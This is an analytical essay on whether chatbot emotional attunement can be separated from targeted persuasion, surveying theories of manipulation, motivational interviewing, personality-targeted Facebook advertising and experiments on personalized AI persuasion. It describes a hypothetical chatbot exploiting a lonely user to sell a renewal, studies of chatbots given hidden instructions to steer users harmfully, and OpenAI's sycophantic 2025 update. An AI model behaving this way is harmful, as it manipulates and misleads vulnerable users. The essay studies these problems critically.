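# Can Training Separate Emotional Attunement from Emotionally Targeted Persuasion?

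## What attunement and targeted persuasion are, and how they could be linked

Emotional attunement means noticing what a person feels and fitting the manner and content of a reply to it, for that person's benefit. Targeted persuasion means tailoring a message to a person's lasting traits, such as extraversion, or passing states, such as sadness, to move them toward a goal the persuader has chosen. A chatbot built on a large language model can do either, using what it has picked up about the user. Whether developers can train a chatbot to be attuned without also making it a better persuader is an open question, and a somewhat urgent one because many people now take personal problems to chatbots.

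Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot at one in the morning that she feels alone, and asks whether to renew her yearly subscription to the app, which runs out tomorrow. The chatbot might acknowledge that loneliness is worse at this hour and ask whether there is someone she could ring in the morning. It would then tell her that she has opened the app four times since the spring, that the price will be the same next week, and that she need not decide tonight. Alternatively, it might open with the same acknowledgement, then add that nights like this are what the app is for, leave out the four visits, and put a renewal button underneath. It could do this without saying anything false.

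Both replies depend on reading her correctly. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) start from nearly the same case, a user who feels alone and has no one to talk to. They raise the general worry that the mechanisms that make a system feel attuned can also be used to exploit its user.

A chatbot's user model is whatever the system has stored or inferred about the person it is talking to. Here it includes the woman's loneliness, the late hour and her four visits. Persuasive leverage is the power to change what someone believes or does, whether or not anybody uses it. The considerate reply has leverage too, because if the woman feels understood, she may well take the advice and let the subscription lapse. The selling reply looks like manipulation, a worse kind of influence that works by exploiting weaknesses or hiding its aim rather than by giving reasons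 the person can weigh. Philosophers have not agreed on this or any other definition of manipulation, but the cases they argue over help show what is wrong with the selling reply.

### What makes influence manipulative

The account closest to the worry about chatbots defines manipulation as hidden influence. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested an early version in 1981, and *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) develops it for the internet. In this version, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a vulnerability in how that person decides. "Covertly" means that the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it. Knowing a person makes this easier because it reveals where and when she is vulnerable. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook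 documents, according to which the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied having used that information to target advertisements but did not deny that it could.

Ordinary examples make it hard to define manipulation as hidden influence. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though both are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are mostly failed attempts at concealment. That may explain a guilt trip, but it hardly explains a teenager nagging for a phone.

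Rival accounts define manipulation by its effect on reasoning. For Joseph Raz, manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". In later versions by Jason Hanna, Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo, the manipulator makes a person's reasoning work worse, rather than bypassing it, by interfering with how well she responds to the reasons she has. Emotional appeals are a problem for these accounts. Graphic pictures of lungs damaged by smoking can move people who learn nothing new from them, yet few would call the pictures manipulative. One reply is that feelings sometimes count as reasons, but as Noggle observes, we would still need to know which appeals to feeling are bad, and that is close to the original question. The same problem arises for attunement, because a definition that condemned every appeal to feeling would condemn the considerate reply along with the one meant to sell something.

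In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The definition fits the selling reply best, since loneliness at one in the morning is such a weakness. But the considerate reply also responds to her loneliness, so the definition distinguishes the two replies mainly by the words "playing on".

These accounts are mostly about human manipulators. Noggle considers an algorithm that tests different notifications and keeps whichever hold users' attention. It might settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, although it has no human-like intentions. Michael Klenk's account fits this case better. He sees manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which one influences someone while disregarding whether the method shows her any reason to do what one wants. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict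 definition will succeed and treats manipulation as a cluster of features that come in degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many purposes in applied ethics, we identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether it is a problem.

One candidate feature can be struck off at once, and that is influence itself. A surgeon has to describe an operation in terms of survival or of death, and patients are more likely to agree when they hear of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality rate. Some influence is therefore unavoidable. (It does not follow that deliberate influence is harmless. Noggle's comparison is with a man on a packed underground train, where everyone bumps into everyone, who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door.)

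The size of the effect also doesn't show whether an influence is manipulative. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people ask a chatbot about an everyday problem such as loneliness, investing or data privacy. Some of the chatbots had hidden instructions to steer the user in a harmful or prosocial direction, and the researchers measured belief in a relevant statement before and after. When they ran existing automated manipulation detectors on the conversations, the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. The detectors may be poor, but the philosophers' cases give an independent reason to expect this result, since kindness can influence someone greatly and attempts at manipulation can fail.

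### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing, a counselling method, is the hardest case to fit into a clean division between attunement and targeted persuasion. William Miller first described it in 1983, for problem drinkers, and developed it with Stephen Rollnick. In *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, Miller and Rollnick (2023) define it as a way of talking with people about change that strengthens their own motivation and commitment, and they count more than 2,000 controlled trials involving it. The counsellor practises attunement by any ordinary standard, asking open questions, affirming the client's strengths, and reflecting back what the client has said and felt.

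Motivational interviewing is also persuasion, as its inventors acknowledge. *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* (Miller and Rollnick, 2009) describes how the counsellor listens for "change talk", anything the client says in favour of changing, and draws it out and reinforces it while taking care not to strengthen remarks on the other side. If a man mentions that beer is the one pleasure left to him and that his daughter has stopped visiting, the counsellor will ask about the daughter. Clients end up, in the paper's words, "talking themselves into change". When a counsellor wants to avoid tipping the decision, Miller and Rollnick recommend a different technique, the decisional balance, which gives equal time to the case for and against changing. This suggests that they don't consider motivational interviewing neutral.

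Part of the persuasion also seems to come from the attunement. In one trial that Miller and Rollnick recount, therapists followed a manual that required a plan for change at the end of a single session, whether or not the client was ready. Overall, the sessions had virtually no effect on drug use. A later analysis of the recordings suggested why. In about two thirds of the clients, commitment grew during the session, and as a group they abstained almost completely over the following year. In the other third, commitment dropped back to zero when planning began, and they kept using drugs often, though half as often as before. A skilled counsellor would have noticed the drop and stopped pressing. This explanation came after the fact, but it agrees with a meta-analysis in which studies without a manual showed twice the effect of studies with one.

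Miller (1994), in *Motivational interviewing*, responded early on to the charge that the method is manipulative, placing it midway between passivity and coercion. The fuller defence, from 2009, is that a counsellor can only draw out motives the client already has, and that the change must be in the client's interest. Miller and Rollnick write that it would be unethical to use the method to sell a product or to fill beds in a private clinic. When a diamond company advertised for a motivational interviewer to help raise its sales, Miller and Rollnick replied in *Non-Ethical Practice of MI* that the method exists for people whose primary concern is the client's wellbeing. Elsewhere they concede that practitioners can use some of the skills for their own ends, and have done so. Compassion, by which they mean a commitment to put the client's welfare first, is supposed to prevent this, but that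 commitment concerns the counsellor's purposes, and the listening skills work with or without it.

Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, give two examples of how motivational interviewing could go wrong. A bookmaker might use it on a thrill-seeker who truly wants to gamble, and something would still be wrong even though he was respecting the man's wishes. An oncologist might steer a patient toward another round of chemotherapy out of real concern and be mistaken about what is best for her. Black and Forsberg also doubt that the method works only when it agrees with the client's own values, because reinforcing any remark in favour of a choice may push a person toward it and may crowd out good reasons against it. They support this with argument rather than data, and they allow that motivational interviewing may still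 be ethically better than the alternatives. But the burden of proof seems to lie with the method's defenders, who need the claim that it cannot work against a client's values and have given little reason to believe it.

### Four questions to ask of an attuned reply

The first test is whose goal the influence serves. The diamond company clearly fails it, and so does a chatbot that brings up loneliness to collect a renewal fee. The oncologist example shows that good intentions are not enough, because the goal has to serve the patient and the persuader is not the only judge of whether it does.

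The means of persuasion matter even when the goal is good. "You have opened the app four times" gives the woman a reason she can weigh. "Nights like this are what the app is for" works mainly because of the hour, and probably wouldn't persuade her at noon. A reason can still be good when it involves her feelings. If the app really had helped her through bad nights, her loneliness would be a good reason to renew, and an attuned reply ought to mention it.

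One test is whether the person would accept the influence if someone disclosed it. A note under the selling reply, for example, might explain that the reply dwells on her loneliness because lonely customers renew more often. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, applies a similar test to dependence: reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Disclosure can also change how well influence works. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim. Some saw an interface that named the chatbot's tactics, highlighted the wording and identified the hidden incentive. Their beliefs shifted 78% less toward the chatbot's aim than those of people who didn't see the interface. But every participant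 faced a harmful aim, and the interface told people outright that they were facing manipulation, so the experiment cannot show whether benign influence would survive the same disclosure. Counselling offers a hint that some would. Miller and Rollnick report that telling clients openly that the choice is theirs often lowers their defences and makes change easier.

The remaining question, whether the content changes or only the manner, is the easiest to turn into a test. If the woman had written at noon in good spirits, the reply should have a different tone but give the same price and the same count of her visits. It should also make the same recommendation, unless her mood is relevant to it. Some changes in content are appropriate, such as the suggestion to call a friend, so a difference is only a reason to look closer.

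Motivational interviewing gets a mixed result on these questions. If the counsellor is honest, the goal is the client's, and many clients would accept the influence if it were explained to them. The influence works through the client's own reasons, but only those on one side of the client's ambivalence. The content also changes a great deal, because the counsellor chooses which side to discuss.

### Three ways attunement could bring leverage

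A system that reads someone well might be more persuasive because it can fit its message to her. Susser and colleagues have this mechanism in mind when they describe platforms that learn a person's weaknesses and adjust to those weaknesses as she uses the platform. This mechanism has received most of the public attention, and researchers have tested it in the field with personality-matched advertisements on Facebook, though how much a better fit adds to persuasion on its own is disputed.

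Attunement might also give a system influence through trust, even if the system doesn't tailor its arguments. People who feel heard confide in the listener, come back, and give the listener's advice more credit than a stranger's. Miller and Rollnick write that their way of listening can build trust "surprisingly quickly", and that people encounter it so rarely that they become eager to talk more. With a chatbot, this could be self-reinforcing, because whatever users confide adds to its model of them. Removing personal data from the system would make its messages fit the user less well, but might leave this trust largely intact.

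The last possible link is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. A model that responds to what people feel may also tell them what they want to hear. This can leave a user more certain of a doubt, or quicker to act on an impulse, than she would have been alone, even though she leads and the model hardly seems to be persuading her. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model behind ChatGPT that did this, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Experiments that train models to be warm bear directly on this link.

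### How training shapes a reply

Which of these links a model has depends partly on how its developer trained it. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then adjust it in two main ways, which OpenAI describes. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model examples of prompts with good responses, written by people or other models, and adjust its internal numbers to make similar responses more probable. The model learns whatever the examples have in common, which may include habits that nobody meant to teach. If every kind reply in the examples also agrees with the user, the model may learn to agree.

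In reinforcement learning, developers supply scores instead of examples to copy. The model writes several responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The training objective is the quantity that training tries to increase. Its signals can cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight developers give each signal shapes the model's behaviour. In the 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up from the woman would show that she liked the reply she got at one in the morning, but either of the two replies might have earned it.

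OpenAI did not intend the result. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intent, so under it the update would not count as manipulation. Under Klenk's definition, the answer would depend on how much care the developers had taken over the way their model was winning approval.

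## Personality-matched advertisements on Facebook

Researchers have tested better fit on a larger scale than any other link between attunement and leverage. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three advertising campaigns, mainly on Facebook, that together reached about 3.7 million people. Advertisements involve no conversation, so the campaigns come close to testing fit without the trust that conversation builds. Matz and colleagues reported up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases when an advertisement suited its viewers' personality. Critics soon questioned whether the matching had caused these gains, and a later review of the wider research put the effect of such targeting close to zero.

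### From Likes to personality

Facebook did not let advertisers target users by personality, but it did let them target users who had liked particular pages or interests. To find out which Likes went with which traits, Matz and colleagues used data from myPersonality, an app that gave Facebook users personality tests between 2007 and 2012 and encouraged them to share their profiles. For each Like, the researchers averaged the extraversion scores of the users who had it. They kept Likes with at least 400 users and near-neutral averages on the four other traits in the standard five-factor model of personality, then picked those with the highest and lowest average extraversion scores. "Making People Laugh" was on the extraverted list and "Stargate" was on the introverted one. Having one Like from a list was enough to put a user in the audience for that list.

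The researchers' model of each user was a single Like, which is a crude guide to personality. Users with the extraverted Likes scored an average of 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion, but users with the introverted Likes scored only 0.20 below it. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical member of the "introverted" audience is still more extraverted than about 42% of people. Facebook gave the researchers only totals for each group, so they never saw anyone's individual data.

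The first campaign ran for a week and advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40. Graphic designers made five advertisements for extraverts, based on adjectives such as "active" and "talkative", and five for introverts, based on adjectives such as "quiet" and "reserved". A panel of 38 women confirmed that the two sets came across as intended. Each audience then saw both the set that matched its personality and the set that did not.

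The second campaign used the same design to promote a crossword app in the United States, but the trait was openness to experience, roughly a preference for novelty over convention. The lists of Likes were further apart than in the first campaign. One averaged 0.59 standard deviations above the mean and the other 0.50 below.

In the third experiment, a games company was already targeting women aged 35 and over who were connected with similar games. The researchers inferred from the women's Likes that they leaned introverted. They then compared the company's usual text for a puzzle game, which promised "intense action", with a gentler one: "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The new text was meant to suit a trait, introversion, but it seems to address a temporary state, since extraverts have hard days too.

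### What the percentages mean in purchases

The headline percentages are relative gains on very low response rates. The table converts the campaign totals that Matz and colleagues published into responses per 100,000 people reached. The first two campaigns compare matched advertisements with mismatched ones, and the third compares them with the company's standard text.

| Campaign and outcome | Matched | Comparison | Difference | Relative gain |
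|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, clicks | 330 | 331 | about 0 | none |
| Beauty retailer, purchases | 15.1 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 54% |
| Crossword app, clicks | 1,523 | 1,109 | 413 | 37% |
| Crossword app, installs | 661 | 507 | 154 | 30% |
| Puzzle game, clicks | 734 | 563 | 170 | 30% |
| Puzzle game, installs | 374 | 324 | 50 | 15% |

The "50% more purchases" figure comes from the beauty retailer. Matched advertisements reached 1,576,505 women, of whom 238 bought something. Mismatched ones reached 1,553,488 women, of whom 152 did. At the mismatched rate, the first group would have made about 154 purchases, so matching added about 84, or one for every 18,800 women reached.

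That could still be worthwhile for the retailer. In the introverted audience, it spent £7.80 on advertising per purchase when the advertisement matched and £15.93 when it did not. But more than 99.98% of the women who saw a matched advertisement bought nothing, so the figures don't support the idea that matching lets an advertiser control the viewer.

The matching effect is the extra persuasion that a message gains from fitting its recipient. Comparing one matched advertisement with one unmatched advertisement is not enough to measure it, because the matched one may simply be better. The campaigns therefore tested both kinds of advertisement on two audiences. The introverted advertisements brought in 7.7 more purchases per 100,000 than the extraverted ones in the introverted audience, but 3.0 fewer in the extraverted audience. If the introverted advertisements had just been better made, they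 would have outsold the extraverted ones by a similar margin in both audiences. The difference between the two results, 10.7, is called the interaction, and half of it is the average advantage of a match over a mismatch.

The 54% advantage comes from comparing matched advertisements with mismatched ones, but an advertiser without personality data would more realistically find the better advertisement and show it to everyone. At the observed rates, showing the introverted advertisements to both audiences would have produced about 13.6 purchases per 100,000, compared with 15.1 with matching. By that comparison, the gain from matching is about 11%.

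In the crossword campaign, an advertiser who ignored personality and showed everyone the low-openness advertisement would have done at least as well as one who matched advertisements to personality. People low in openness installed the app more than twice as often after seeing the advertisement meant for them (9.6 installs per 1,000, against 4.1). People high in openness also installed it slightly more often after the low-openness one (5.4 against 4.8), though that difference could easily be chance.

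The puzzle game ads were shown to only one audience, so this is the weakest of the three tests of matching. Matz and colleagues offer supplementary evidence that the gentler text was not just more appealing in general, but also showing the ads to an extraverted audience would have been a better check.

### Who saw which advertisement

All of these calculations rest on the assumption that similar people saw the matched and mismatched advertisements. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson challenged this assumption in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018) because of the way Facebook delivers advertising.

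An advertiser defines a target audience but usually has money to reach only part of it. Facebook's software selects that part by estimating how likely each person is to respond to each advertisement and favouring those most likely to respond. As responses come in, the software updates its estimates and tends to show each advertisement increasingly to people who resemble its early responders. Two advertisements with the same target audience can therefore reach different people. Braun and Schwartz (2021) explain that comparing the advertisements' results then mixes up how persuasive each one is with how well the platform found customers for it.

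A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an audience contains keen shoppers, who buy at a rate of 20 per 100,000, and reluctant ones, who buy at a rate of 5, and that which advertisement they see doesn't affect whether they buy. If two thirds of the people who see advertisement A are keen shoppers, they will make 15 purchases per 100,000 people. If only one third of the people who see advertisement B are keen shoppers, they will make 10. Advertisement A will appear 50% more effective, although the whole difference comes from who saw it. The beauty retailer's actual rates were very close to 15 and 10.

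In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accept that such algorithms can in general threaten the validity of field studies by introducing unintended differences between audiences, but they think this is unlikely to explain their own pattern of results. The pattern gives their view some support. If Facebook had sent the introverted advertisements to keener shoppers, those advertisements would have done better in both audiences, and the two-audience design would have revealed this. Delivery could have produced a false matching effect only by favouring the introverted advertisements in one audience and the extraverted advertisements in the other. The original results also held when the researchers controlled for age and, in the crossword campaign, for gender.

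Doubts remain, partly because Facebook knows far more about its users than their age and gender. Chance could also produce the pattern more easily than one would expect from such huge samples. The statistical tests treat the people in the beauty campaign as millions of separate cases, but if delivery differed for each combination of audience and advertisement, there were really only four groups. If accidents of delivery randomly tipped each audience's result towards one advertisement or the other, both results would favour the matched advertisement one time in four.

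Another oddity of the beauty campaign is that matching had no effect on clicks. Its whole advantage appeared afterwards on the retailer's website, where 4.6% of people who had clicked on a matched advertisement bought something, compared with 3.0% of those who had clicked on an unmatched one. Perhaps matched advertisements made people more inclined to buy without making them more likely to click. But the same pattern would appear if the matched advertisements had reached people who were already more likely to buy.

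In the crossword campaign, 18,210 people low in openness saw the advertisement that matched their personality and 8,926 saw the other. Random assignment with equal odds would not have produced this difference, though the campaign's higher spending on the matching advertisement may explain it.

Many other studies share this problem with the one by Matz and colleagues. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (2025) reviews 133 published studies that relied on the platforms' own tools for comparing advertisements. Those tools do not assign people truly at random, yet most of the studies present themselves as randomized experiments. The problem is unlikely to go away soon. Braun and Schwartz (2024) argue that platforms have little incentive to help anyone separate the effect of an advertisement from the effect of their targeting. According to the American Marketing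 Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), the platforms may be unable to list or reproduce the factors their algorithms use.

Nobody has shown that delivery caused the 2017 results, and it would explain the crossover in the beauty campaign less easily than a plain difference between two advertisements. But the main advantage of a field experiment is that randomization rules out such explanations, and it can't rule out delivery here.

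### Weak prediction and weak matching

For personality targeting to work, advertisers have to infer personality from digital traces, and the tailored messages have to work better than ordinary ones. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) examine both steps in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies first published online in 2025. They find that digital traces predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, and that personality-tailored messages have negligible effects on behaviour. Once they control for flaws in design and evaluation, the effectiveness of the whole procedure approaches zero.

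The 5% figure may surprise readers who have heard that computers know us better than our families do. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, for example, repeats the well-known claim that an algorithm with 300 of a person's Likes can judge their personality more accurately than their spouse can. But the algorithm needs all 300 Likes to do this, and it could be more accurate than a spouse while still missing most of the differences between people. Perla and colleagues add another explanation, that the accuracy a study reports depends mainly on how rigorous the study was, and much less on the type of model or data.

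The two weaknesses compound each other. Predicting 5% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about .22, the square root of .05. If an advertiser splits 100,000 people at the midpoint of their predicted extraversion, and scores follow a bell curve, about 57% will land in the correct half, compared with 50% by coin toss. Suppose also that matching has as large an effect as the beauty campaign seemed to show, with 15 purchases per 100,000 people after a match and 10 after a mismatch. Assigning ads by coin toss would then produce 12.5 purchases per 100,000 people, while assigning them by predicted personality would produce about 12.9 (57% of 15 plus 43% of 10), an increase of about 3%.

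That calculation is generous because it assumes the 50% advantage is accurate. If a true match produces only 10% more purchases than a mismatch (11 against 10), the model adds about 0.07 purchases per 100,000 people, or one for every 1.4 million.

Matz and colleagues used one Like per person, which predicts personality only weakly, so they regard their results as a conservative estimate of what better profiling could do. That must be right if the effect is real, but it is surprising that such a weak measure found so large an effect. If everyone below the mean counts as an introvert, the averages for the two lists of Likes imply that introverts made up about 58% of the introverted audience and 29% of the extraverted one. For personality alone to have produced the purchase rates in the beauty campaign, introverts would have had to buy at a rate of about 23 per 100,000 after an introverted advertisement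 and almost never after an extraverted one. This is a rough calculation from 390 purchases and could be well off, but it is still hard to believe that an extraverted cosmetics advertisement puts introverted women off so completely. Either the way the advertisements were delivered contributed to the result, or the Likes reflected tastes and circumstances that have little to do with extraversion.

### Why other experiments find a larger effect

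A much larger body of research seems to contradict this conclusion. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments with more than 206,000 participants. The experiments tested motivational matching, which means fitting a message to people's goals, needs or values. For example, a charity might tell sociable volunteers about the people they will meet and altruistic ones about the good they will do. The average correlation between receiving a matched message and being persuaded was .20 (95% confidence interval .18 to .22). This means the typical person who saw a matched message responded more favourably than about 65% of those who saw the comparison message.

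Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues left the Facebook campaigns out of that average because the group sizes were so unequal that they suggested a lack of randomization, and because the campaigns would have outweighed all the other studies. Including them and one other very large report would have raised the average number of participants per study from 293 to 40,655.

The gap between .20 and nearly zero may exist partly because people in laboratories report attitudes, while advertisers need behaviour. University students made up the samples in 64% of the experiments, and researchers nearly always measured attitudes and intentions on the day people saw the message. Only nine of the 5,251 effects concern attitudes one to six months later. For self-reported behaviour, the average correlation falls to .08.

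For behaviour that researchers observed directly or took from records such as purchases, though, the figure is .18, almost as high as for attitudes. The low figure for self-reports may be due in large part to the many trials on smoking, which dealt with a hard habit to break and often followed people for months. So the difference between attitudes and behaviour cannot explain the whole gap.

How the experimenters knew people's motives probably matters more. In many of the experiments, they put a motive in people's minds beforehand, for instance with a task that made them think about safety or ambition, or they matched the message to the product, praising chocolate for its taste and a granola bar for its nutrition. They didn't have to find out anything about the person. Studies that manipulated the motive this way had an average matching effect of .22. Studies that measured it, usually with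 a questionnaire, averaged .17, and those that inferred it from membership of a group, such as a nationality, averaged .14. (The difference between .17 and .14 is not statistically significant.) None of these methods resembles guessing a trait from a Facebook Like. If an advertiser had to rely on predictions that correlate .22 with the truth, a matching effect of .17 would shrink to about .04, and the results of the two meta-analyses would no longer differ much.

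The effect of matching also depends on the comparison message. Matching had an average effect of .30 when the alternative conflicted with people's motives, such as a liberal argument shown to conservatives, but .17 when the alternative was a generic message that everyone received. Part of the apparent benefit of a good match is therefore the harm done by a bad one. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out that when the main concern is avoiding bad matches, a single well-chosen message might achieve this more cheaply. The beauty campaign seems to be an example, since its advantage shrank from 54% to 11% when compared with the best single set of advertisements.

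There are also reasons to trust the average of .20 less than its narrow confidence interval suggests. Very few of the experiments were preregistered, and in those with two audiences, suspiciously many results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effects also vary so much that Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimate a new test could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from -.38, where matching backfires, to .66. Motives also differ from personality traits, since a charity can more easily work out what to write if it knows that someone volunteers to meet people than if it knows only that she is extraverted.

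Despite the Facebook findings, fitting a message to its recipient can work. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies of personality-tailored political advertisements, some of which carried a pop-up warning about the targeting. The tailored advertisements kept an advantage despite the warning. This suggests that disclosure may not neutralize targeting, though a brief pop-up is a weaker remedy than the detailed interface that Smith and colleagues tested. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, also found that personalized messages written by ChatGPT had more influence than non-personalized ones.

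Matz and colleagues recognized in 2017 that the same method could direct people with early signs of depression to professional help, or casino advertisements to people whose traits make them prone to gambling. They also expected targeting to move from stable traits to passing moods. That might make it more effective because, as Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues explain, a message that suits someone's usual disposition can fail if she doesn't feel that way when it arrives. They suggest that this may be why motives created on the spot produced larger effects than motives measured as lasting traits.

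A chatbot is well placed to avoid both difficulties. Facebook's advertisers had to guess a user's personality from, for example, a television programme she once liked. A chatbot user may say directly what she wants and how she feels, in which case predicting her personality, the weak first step in the calculation, matters much less.

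## Chatbots told about the person they are persuading

Researchers can directly test whether personal information makes a chatbot more persuasive by giving it facts about the person it is talking to. In the largest such test so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Personal information increased the chatbots' persuasive effect by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Telling a chatbot to use plenty of facts increased it about five times as much.

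### Three ways to personalize a political argument

Participants first rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. They then chatted with a model instructed to argue for the position, and rated their agreement again. They could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

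The researchers personalized these conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's starting score and explanation to the model's instructions. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with personal data. The data included the participant's score and explanation, plus nine other facts such as age, education, political party and trust in AI.

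The last method used a separate model, called a reward model, to score possible replies by predicting how far each would shift the participant's view. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the highest-scoring one. In the personalized version, the reward model had the participant's data too.

Personalization added 0.43 points across all three methods (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The methods gave similar results, and none added more than one point. The table compares this gain with others from the same experiments.

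| Change | Compared with | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, all methods | No personal data | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | No such fine-tuning | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Reward model, open models | No reward model | 2.32 |
| Reward model, commercial models | No reward model | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | Instruction only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
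| Ten times the computing power in training | The smaller model | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The last row is perhaps the most surprising. The advantage of the newer GPT-4o over the older version was eight times the gain from personal data, although OpenAI presumably did not update the model to argue better about British politics.

Most of the larger gains came with an increase in factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions, and across these, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the chatbots gained about as much from the personal data as they would from one and a half extra claims. Two of the sets told the model to fit its case to the listener, one by appealing to her moral values and the other by drawing out her views before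 arguing. Both worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

The extra facts were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims did not seem to be more persuasive than true ones, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

These results are reassuring about personal data, but less so about attunement. A chatbot that starts without a profile of its user still learns about her as they talk, and can respond to what she says. The experiments therefore measured how much a profile prepared in advance adds to a conversation's persuasiveness, and understanding the person could have a larger effect. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Some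 of that difference may come from responding to the person, although a conversation can also include more facts.

The data were also the kind a survey collects, and included nothing like the knowledge that a woman is lonely at one in the morning.

### Two comparisons that changed the picture

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal data does help. In the study, 900 people in the United States took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these details "astutely".

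GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than the human opponents. It raised the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent after the debate by 81.2%, relative to debates between two people (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). If a participant had a 50% chance of agreeing more after debating a human, that chance would be about 64% after debating GPT-4 with the data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by only 21.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters who received the data did no better than those who did not.

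Both of GPT-4's results are comparisons with humans, so they don't show whether the personal data made the difference. Testing that requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The article originally reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error and that the correct value was 0.07. The estimated advantage of having the data is 48.7%, with a confidence interval from -2.9% to 127.6%. Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalization helped.

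The corrected result is compatible with no matching effect, but also with a very large one. Each of the four main conditions had only 150 debates, far too few to detect an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. The debates also differed from the conversations in that study because GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not win by presenting many facts. Choosing the right argument for the listener might matter more when there is room for only a few. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test in an experiment that varied both the length of the replies and the personal data.

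*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with about 6,500 people. Chatbots argued for a side in the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs, or the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers then used language models to label the transcripts for 27 persuasion strategies and looked for the strategies associated with the largest changes of mind. Personalization and the use of facts were the strongest predictors of success.

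In Canada and Poland, chatbots that were not allowed to personalize their arguments persuaded participants about as well as those that were, and the difference was not statistically significant. A campaign that had only the transcripts would have missed this and concluded that it should personalize. Preventing the chatbots from using facts and evidence reduced their effect by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland.

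One likely reason personalization looked so effective in the transcripts is that some people talk more openly about what worries them. They give the chatbot more to personalize with, and they may also be more willing to change their minds. Personalization would then accompany successful persuasion without causing it. The same caution applies to any claim that attuned conversations persuade better, if it rests on selecting successful conversations and noting how attuned they were.

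### Whether demographics are the wrong data

Alternatively, the chatbots may have had the wrong information. Matz, Teeny and colleagues, whose finding in favour of personalized messages came up earlier, used psychological characteristics instead of demographics. In seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, they asked ChatGPT for messages suited to characteristics such as personality traits, political ideology and moral values. The prompts were very short. One asked only for an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic".

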